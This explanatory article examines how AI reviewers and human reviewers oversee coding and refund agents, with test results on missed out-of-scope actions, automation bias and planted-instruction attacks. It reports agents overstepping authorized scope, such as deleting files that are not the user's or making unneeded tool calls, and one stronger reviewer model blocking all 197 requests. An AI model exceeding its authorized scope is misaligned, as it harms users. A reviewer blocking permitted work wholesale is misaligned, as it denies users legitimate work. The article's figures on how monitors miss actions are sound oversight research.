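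Users can overrule a block in either product. In Codex, the user's approval covers only one retry of one exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### A test with limits that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They used the same 128 requests as Ji and colleagues. The requests ask an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches (separate lines of work on a program). Each request has an answer key listing what the agent may change. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit.

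The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted set, and the reviewers approved most of them:

| Product | Reviewer model | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

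The reviewers could hardly tell authorized actions from out-of-scope ones. Those in Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of authorized actions than of out-of-scope ones, although differences this small could be due to chance.

Most of these errors occurred because the reviewer had no access to the relevant rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. In manual mode, the user who made the request also approves the actions and knows whose files they meant. A model that replaces the user lacks this information unless someone writes it down.

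Agents rarely make up for the gap by asking clarifying questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that in a related benchmark of vague instructions, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Auto mode may add to the problem because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask.

### Why stronger models did not solve the problem

Yang and colleagues sent the recorded decisions to a stronger model from each company. Codex's reviewer had approved 77 of the 84 out-of-scope actions when it reviewed them again, and the stronger model approved 82. For Qwen Code, approvals rose from 25 to 26 of 35.

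With the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but only because the model refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code fails closed, so each refusal counted as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Nine models also judged the same actions under one common procedure. The setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorized ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones. Adding tool results and facts about each target, such as its owner, barely changed the overall miss rate, which was 58% without this information and 59% with it. Knowing who owns a file doesn't help a reviewer that hasn't been told whether that person's files are off limits.

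Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, stronger models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended. A stronger model can make better use of evidence in the conversation, but it can't reliably guess a limit that the user has given no sign of.

### What changed when the request stated the scope

Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, giving the permitted environment, owner and software component. For example, a statement might permit deleting only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login software. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions with and without the statement:

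| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the reviewers had new information rather than a different threshold. The figures for the original request differ from those in the first test because the reviewers don't always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

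Once the rules were explicit, facts about the target became useful. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut them to 2%. Tool results helped most with job cancellations, where the command contains only a number. With the scope stated, the models missed 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

Some of Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. Its reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible. A refund reviewer that worked this way might approve an unauthorized $15 refund because the amount is small.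 The shop should tell its reviewer not to approve unauthorized refunds, even small ones.

Stating the scope also helped the agents. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

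These results are close to a best case. The researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, whereas a busy user will forget things. Nobody in the study tried to deceive the reviewers, and all the out-of-scope actions came from one benchmark that leaves limits out on purpose.

### Why results differ so much between tests

Other researchers have tested auto mode on different kinds of danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's reviewer and counted the tasks that ended in harm. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) tested auto mode on tool calls that a task didn't need and gave more weight to the more harmful ones. Anthropic reported a test of planted instructions in August 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

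| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that overstepped | 17% missed |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 actions outside mostly unstated limits | 54% missed |
| Sharma and colleagues | Calls the task didn't need | 30% allowed, weighted by harm |
| Wu and colleagues, SABER | 682 tasks, each with its own danger | 14.8% ended in harm |
| Wu and colleagues, YoloFS-Ext | 102 tasks with harm hidden in a program | 62.7% ended in harm |
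| Anthropic, August, quoted by Willison | 720 attempts to plant instructions | None succeeded |

The results differ partly because the tests define errors differently. Sharma and colleagues count any unneeded call, even a harmless check of an account balance, though they give such calls little weight. Auto mode let through far more than the other four defenses they tested, which allowed between 8% and 13%. Most of the other defenses create a policy for each task, while auto mode mainly checks for actions that are destructive or leave the user's trusted environment.

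Tests that count outcomes measure the agent as well as the reviewer, because an attack can fail either when the reviewer blocks it or when the agent never follows the planted instruction. In Yang and colleagues' study, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 732 runs with planted instructions, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. The 720 failed attacks are good news for users, but they don't show how well the reviewer would do if the agent did follow a planted instruction. Willison also wants more independent confirmation.

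How well a reviewer works also depends on the evidence it has. In the YoloFS-Ext tasks, the user asks the agent to run a program that also deletes or overwrites an important file, and neither the request nor the command reveals this. Auto mode prevented little of the harm, which occurred in 71.6% of these tasks without any reviewer. A stricter reviewer wouldn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewer the whole conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks in which the program was harmless.

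Their system, Caper, instead runs each command in a sandbox without network access and shows the reviewer which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, it cut harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9% and blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so a shop couldn't test a real payment this way, but the refund service could show the reviewer a preview with the order, card and amount.

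### Writing down the refund agent's scope

A company that wants to know how an AI reviewer will perform should look for a test that resembles its own requests. It can also improve the requests. Suppose an employee at the shop gives the refund agent this instruction:

> Clear last week's kettle complaints.

The agent might refund a customer who only asked how to descale a kettle, offer store credit, or close a ticket that a colleague is already handling. A reviewer could reasonably approve all of these, since each one helps to clear the complaints. A better instruction states the limits:

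> Work only on kettle tickets received June 1–7 and assigned to me. Refund an order only if it belongs to the customer who wrote and they report that the kettle arrived damaged. Refund the original card, up to the price paid minus any earlier refunds, and never more than $200. Do not offer store credit, cancel orders or change account details. If a condition is not met, or you cannot tell from the records whether it is, leave the ticket open and send it to me. These limits apply even to small amounts.

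If the agent now proposes a refund on a colleague's ticket, the reviewer has a rule to apply. The reviewer also needs the facts, so the shop should supply the ticket's owner, the order record and the customer's message with each proposed refund. The message can contain planted instructions, so the shop should label it as the customer's claim and take everything else from its own database.

Limits that apply to every task belong in a standing policy, so that employees don't have to remember them. In Claude Code, both the agent and the reviewer read the project's instruction file, and administrators can add rules for the reviewer in ordinary prose. Some of these rules block an action whatever the user says, while others allow it if the user specifically asks for it. For example, Anthropic says that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

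A limit stated only in conversation is less secure because auto mode's reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, and the limit can disappear when the program condenses a long session. The refund service already enforces the $200 maximum and the choice of card in code, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the customer's message reports a kettle that arrived damaged.

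## How human review works and where it fails

The refund agent is instructed to send a ticket to an employee whenever the records don't show whether a refund is due. The employee may know things that aren't in the records, but will also miss some bad refunds. Researchers have studied this kind of error for decades in cockpits, control rooms, baggage screening and radiology, so most measurements of it come from those fields rather than from work with AI agents.

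### Five forms of review

People can review an agent's work at different moments, and each choice leaves a different gap.

| Form of review | What the employee decides | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Each refund and each reply, before it takes effect | Any single bad action | Actions the employee approves without reading |
| Approving a plan | The agent's list of intended steps, before it starts | A wrong approach | Steps that depart from the plan, and wrong values filled in later |
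| Deciding escalated cases | Only the cases an automated check flags | Bad actions among the flagged cases, and needless blocks | Every bad action the check fails to flag |
| Checking samples afterwards | A random selection of yesterday's refunds | Further repeats of the same error | Single losses, and harm that nobody can undo |
| Hearing appeals | Complaints from customers | Wrong refusals, if the customer objects | Errors in the customer's favor |

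Requiring a person to approve every action gives them the most chances to prevent harm, but an agent can propose actions faster than anyone can read them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that in systems with many agents, oversight can reach its capacity before people can intervene.

Reviewing an agent's plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and plain sentences are easier to judge than commands. But the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

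A random sample is much more likely to catch a repeated error than a rare one. Suppose an employee checks a random 200 of 10,000 actions. If ten actions are dangerous, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 18%. If a faulty rule has caused 100 bad refunds, the chance of catching at least one is about 87%.

Escalating only blocked actions to an employee raises the proportion of dangerous actions among those they review. In the earlier example, about one in twelve blocked actions was dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all actions. The employee therefore finds real problems fairly often, which helps because people tend to miss what they seldom see.

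Appeals depend on somebody having a reason to complain. A customer may write again if the agent refuses a refund, but probably won't if it refunds $600 for a $60 kettle.

### What people add

The best reason to involve a person is that they may know things that aren't in the records. For example, an employee might know that a courier's van crashed on Tuesday, which would explain a dozen broken kettles from one route. Most of the AI reviewers' wrong approvals in Yang and colleagues' tests happened because the reviewers lacked this kind of unwritten knowledge.

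People can also judge situations that nobody planned for. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so testing before release can't cover everything an agent might do. Someone has to assess unexpected actions while the agent is running. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) discusses a similar argument for discretion in government, where an official can weigh circumstances that a rigid rule leaves out.

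A person can also answer for a decision. The employee can explain a refusal to the customer, and the shop can ask why a strange payment went through. Feeling responsible may make people more careful, but a company can't easily produce that feeling. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in flight scenarios where they could wrongly rely on automation, and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

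A human reviewer can change the rule as well as decide the case. After the fifth complaint about one batch of kettles, an employee can ask the shop to stop selling the batch and refund every buyer. An AI reviewer that only approves or blocks would keep judging the complaints one at a time.

These advantages depend on working conditions. An employee who has five seconds to review each refund, can't open the order record and needs a manager's permission to refuse will provide almost none of them.

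### Missing what the automated check misses

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. Skitka describes one of the original experiments in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered on a screen. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events.

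The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students knew the aid could fail because Skitka's team had told them so. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An automated check can therefore improve a reviewer's overall performance while making the reviewer worse at catching problems the check misses.

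This matters when a company estimates the combined protection from its safeguards. Suppose an automated check misses 10% of bad refunds, and an employee working alone would miss 3%, the rate for Skitka's unaided students. If their errors were independent, only 0.3% of bad refunds would get past both. But if the employee relies on the check as the aided students did, and misses 41% of the bad refunds that the check lets through, 4.1% of all bad refunds will get past both.

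### Following a wrong recommendation

Skitka's aid also gave six wrong instructions, such as an instruction to respond to a gauge in its normal range. Although the students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid could be wrong, they followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

A related effect is anchoring, in which people who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. Skitka's experiment can't separate anchoring from a failure to look at the gauges, because none of the students judged a gauge before the aid gave its instruction. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often when they saw it first. An approval screen that opens with "Recommended: refund $60" creates the conditions for anchoring, because the employee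 sees the agent's answer before reading the customer's message.

### Missing what is rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with simulated baggage X-rays in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* estimates that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening.

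People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects in each image and decided more quickly that no target was there. Stopping early saves time, and the decision is usually right because most images contain no target.

The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often people find it. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, an employee who catches inflated amounts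 every week could still miss the year's only refund to a stolen account.

All of these experiments involve searching pictures, so their percentages don't transfer to reading refund requests. But an employee who has learned that nearly every request is fine has the same reason to stop looking early.

### Losing attention over time

Attention also declines during a long watch, even when the person is trying. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial control rooms, cites experiments published by Mackworth in 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which leaves open who notices when the alarm fails.

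The half-hour limit may not apply directly to approving refunds. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that vigilance experiments use signals that appear only briefly, while a screener's image stays until the screener moves on. A refund request also stays on the screen, so a tired employee can read it again. Attention can still decline under those conditions. In an experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

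### Losing the skill to step in

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation removes the practice a person needs to take over. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases with little recent practice, usually when something has already gone wrong.

Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner. As evidence, Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot. These studies compared beginners with experts and did not follow anyone's skill as it declined, so they don't show how quickly skills fade.

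Knowledge of the current situation fades too. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. An employee who opens one escalated ticket in the middle of a long exchange hasn't had that preparation.

Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of an automated plant, who had once run it by hand, would be succeeded by people without that experience. Similarly, refund desk employees who handled complaints before the agent was introduced know what a false claim looks like, but someone who has only ever approved the agent's proposals may not.

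Review is also harder when the machine is better than the person. Bainbridge asks how a person can tell which of the machine's decisions to accept if a company automated them because human judgment wasn't good enough. The reviewer can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall. This problem is mild for a cracked kettle but more serious for a long program written by a coding agent.

### Policies that assume review works

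Lawmakers and officials often require a person to oversee an algorithm without asking whether people can do it. Green surveyed 41 policies that require such oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, since officials can point to the person in charge of checking it. Vendors and agencies then avoid responsibility for a tool that they, not the reviewer, chose.

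Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Green also discusses a study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Since oversight can work, there is good reason to test a particular group of reviewers instead of assuming that they will succeed or fail.

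### How people review coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how people respond to approval prompts. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

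The 97% approval rate alone does not show that people were careless. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer should approve those. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only those 10 would approve 99.9% of the prompts.

The approval rate also doesn't show which prompts people refused. Two reviewers could each refuse 300 of the 10,000 prompts. One reads everything and refuses all ten dangerous commands, along with 290 that seem unnecessary. The other refuses prompts at random and will probably stop none of the ten. Both have an approval rate of 97%, and only a test with commands already known to be dangerous would tell them apart.

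The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage with some requests. Users see plans less often, and plans describe the work in terms they care about. But users may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% reflects differences in the questions as well as in attention.

The settings are stronger evidence that review often doesn't happen, because a person can't examine a command that never produces a prompt. Some users may have had good reason to bypass the checks, since doing so is less risky on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable, and Anthropic's figures don't separate such cases. The company published the figures to support replacing most prompts with its AI reviewer, but the counts don't depend on that argument.

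### The case that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They say that current products make reviewers worse at reviewing. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's steps, which arrive in long, fast-changing streams of text. They respond by taking shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. The more work they hand over, the less they practice the skills they need to find mistakes.

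They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident summaries and simplified plans, even if no developer intends it. Reviewers can then approve these even more easily without thinking.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its evidence for declining skill comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early studies such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how a person's ability to review an agent changes over months. The individual mechanisms have good support, but the claim that reviewing agents steadily damages reviewers is still a prediction.

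Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorize the action. That difference makes the task harder, but people may still adapt, and only studies that follow reviewers over time could show whether they do.

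### Remedies and their results

The paper lists many ways to support reviewers. These five could all work at a refund desk:

| Remedy | What the shop would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Add known bad refunds to the queue and tell the employee afterwards | Helped in laboratory searches, mainly for targets like the planted ones |
| Rotation | Move employees between reviewing the agent and handling tickets themselves | Indirect only |
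| Shifts | Divide long periods of review among several employees | Indirect only |
| Deliberate friction | Make the employee do some thinking before approving | Delays and reminders did little; recording a decision first is more promising |
| Interfaces that restore context | Show the order, the customer's message and earlier refunds together | Indirect only |

**Planted errors** have the most direct support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In another block, about half of the students also saw 50 extra trials scattered among the ordinary ones. Each extra trial contained a T, and feedback showed students where it was. The other students saw their extra trials in one batch, and half of those trials contained a T. Both versions helped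 students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit was fairly narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planted targets helped most with the letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students directed their attention to shapes resembling that letter, but it did not show that they searched more of the screen. A shop that plants only inflated amounts might therefore train its employees to notice little else. It should plant several kinds of error, including refunds to the wrong customer.

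How many cases to plant is also uncertain. Becker and colleagues planted one for every five ordinary trials, which would mean 20 fake requests for an employee who reviews 100 real ones. Two a day would be more practical, but the experiment doesn't show whether so few would help. Even a small number would let the shop estimate the employee's miss rate, which it can't learn from ordinary logs.

Airports already do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Authorities mainly use it to train screeners and to identify those who need more training.

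Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator will stop trusting it. Telling employees promptly which errors were planted should reduce that risk.

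**Deliberate friction** often fails when it only slows people down. Becker and colleagues review studies in which a forced delay did not eliminate people's tendency to miss rare targets, and showing people the areas they had not yet looked at didn't help. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor telling students that they must verify every instruction had any effect on errors. Bainbridge noted that operators who must keep a written log can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

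Students whom Skitka's team taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions from an automated aid, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid did not alert them.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the machine's. This addresses anchoring directly, since reviewers have no answer to anchor to when they decide. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so a company may have to require this step rather than make it optional.

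Letting reviewers correct mistakes may be the least burdensome kind of friction. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could change their last answer. Some misses were therefore hasty responses to targets people had noticed. The shop could hold each approved refund for a minute and let the employee undo it.

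**Rotation and shifts** follow from the research on attention and skill, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of either with people who review agents. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At the refund desk, an employee could spend the first hour of the day answering complaints without the agent. This would keep the employee familiar with ordinary claims, but work would be slower during that hour.

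**Interfaces that restore context** are also mostly untested for this purpose. More information doesn't always help. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations can be wrong and can increase trust when it isn't warranted. An approval screen should therefore show the evidence itself, such as the customer's photograph and the order record, not just the agent's summary.

Adding a second reviewer is a common proposal, but whether it helps seems to depend on how the two people work together. In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs made as many errors as 48 people working alone. Each pair shared one screen and one aid, and the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Two people who judge the same case separately might do better, although the studies that Becker and colleagues review have conflicting results on whether this helps with rare targets.

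Rewards can also direct attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets rather than equal, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. A shop that pays employees per ticket closed rewards speed. It could instead give credit for finding planted errors, as long as it also counts the valid refunds employees wrongly refuse.

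## Human and automated review tested on the same decisions

Planted errors can also show whether a person or a machine reviews better, if both judge the same cases. Anthropic published such a test in August 2026, alongside its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which they worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Anthropic also tested auto mode's AI reviewer on the same commands.

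The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining cells:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
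| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. The 5.2% figure is based on six blocked commands, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the difference.

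The overlap in errors only partly explains why this gain was small. If the testers had blocked the missed commands at their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, and total detection would have reached 90.5%. Their low overall blocking rate mattered more, since reviewers who stopped half of the missed commands would have raised detection to 94.5%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how any one person's reviewing changed. The sessions that reached 50 prompts may also have differed in other ways. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them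 reliable reviewers.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

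At that severity or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because these run longer and contain more unusual actions, the rate would be 2.4%, even though the risk per session would be the same in both modes. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged or total sessions in either mode.

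The users may have differed too, because auto mode was still optional. Developers who work on live databases may have been more likely to keep manual approval, and they have more chances to damage one. Some harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt, under permission rules the users had written themselves.

The model that graded the sessions could also have biased the comparison. If it tends to treat vague requests as permission, as auto mode's reviewer sometimes does, it would count some unauthorized actions as requested and make auto mode look safer than it was. People could check for this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used, but Anthropic does not report such a check. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

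### How far the experiment's result extends

The testers were not working on their own projects and lost nothing they cared about if a command deleted files in the test environment. Developers protecting their own work might read more carefully. Other features of the study may have made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Dangerous prompts may also be rarer in ordinary work, and people miss rare problems more often.

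Each person saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment can't show how reviewers differ. About one reviewer in seven may read every prompt, or every reviewer may read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could find the careful reviewers and give them the job, but in the second it would have to change the job itself.

The published results also leave out needless blocks, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions, but it gives no comparable figure for the testers. It also does not say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, auto mode's 116 misses might come from one or two kinds of command, and its 89% score would be less certain than it appears from the number of testers.

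Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published the results to support a change to the product. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The gap is large enough to remain despite most of these doubts. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 54%. However, this applies to clearly dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode misses far more when the request leaves the limits unclear. In those cases, the user may be the only one who knows the limits.

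The experiment measured how people respond to routine prompts while doing something else, not what an expert can find in a careful review. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

People can do much better when judging safety is the whole task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online judged whether plans for AI agents were safe. Without AI help, groups of three identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans by vote. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Claude Code testers' 13.6%, because the dangers were different and each answer combined three opinions. But it suggests that the testers' low rate reflects how they encountered the danger more than an inability to recognize it.

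Even an expert who reviews a production change after reading an AI agent's recommendation may contribute less independent judgment than the company expects. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake.

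### Content moderation

Content moderators are closer to the careful reviewer in Anthropic's advice, because judging material is their job. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 social media videos. Both had to identify videos that advertisers might want to avoid, such as those featuring drugs or military conflict.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two best models, missed 2% of the unsuitable videos, and the human reviewers missed 3%. But the precision figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless videos and the reviewers about 2%. The human reviews cost $974 and the model's cost $56. The comparison somewhat favors the reviewers, because the correct answers came from their own labels, which a senior colleague had only partly checked.

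Newer models did better in a comparison at Pinterest, but none was clearly better than a trained reviewer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) scored the models and trained reviewers against experts' decisions in two policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual error rates confidential, so the table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each error rate and that of a single review by one trained person. Negative numbers mean fewer errors.

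| Reviewer | Misses, area A | False flags, area A | Misses, area B | False flags, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | −3.3 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | +8.0 | −2.7 | +7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.0 | +3.3 | −8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +14.0 | −2.7 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Three models, majority vote | +5.0 | −2.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Gemini missed less prohibited content than the trained reviewer but flagged more harmless content, while GPT-5.4 missed more and flagged less harmless content. A vote among three models came close to matching one person in area B, and a vote among three people was better than one person on every measure. Pinterest still chose models for this work because they cut the cost by more than a factor of ten and the waiting time by about a factor of 15. It uses the labels only to estimate how much prohibited content users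 see, so a wrong label doesn't remove anyone's post.

Neither study reports how often people and models failed on the same items, but Levi and colleagues give examples where only one of them erred. All six models misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug-related, while the human reviewer classified it correctly. All six recognized the violent theme in a video about a fictional serial killer, but the reviewer at first missed it.

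### Fraud and faked photographs

Models did clearly better than ordinary people in a test on investment fraud. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, asked 1,201 people and seven models to advise investors. In their first answers, people endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time. The models never did, so a human reviewer would have had no fraud endorsements to correct in those answers.

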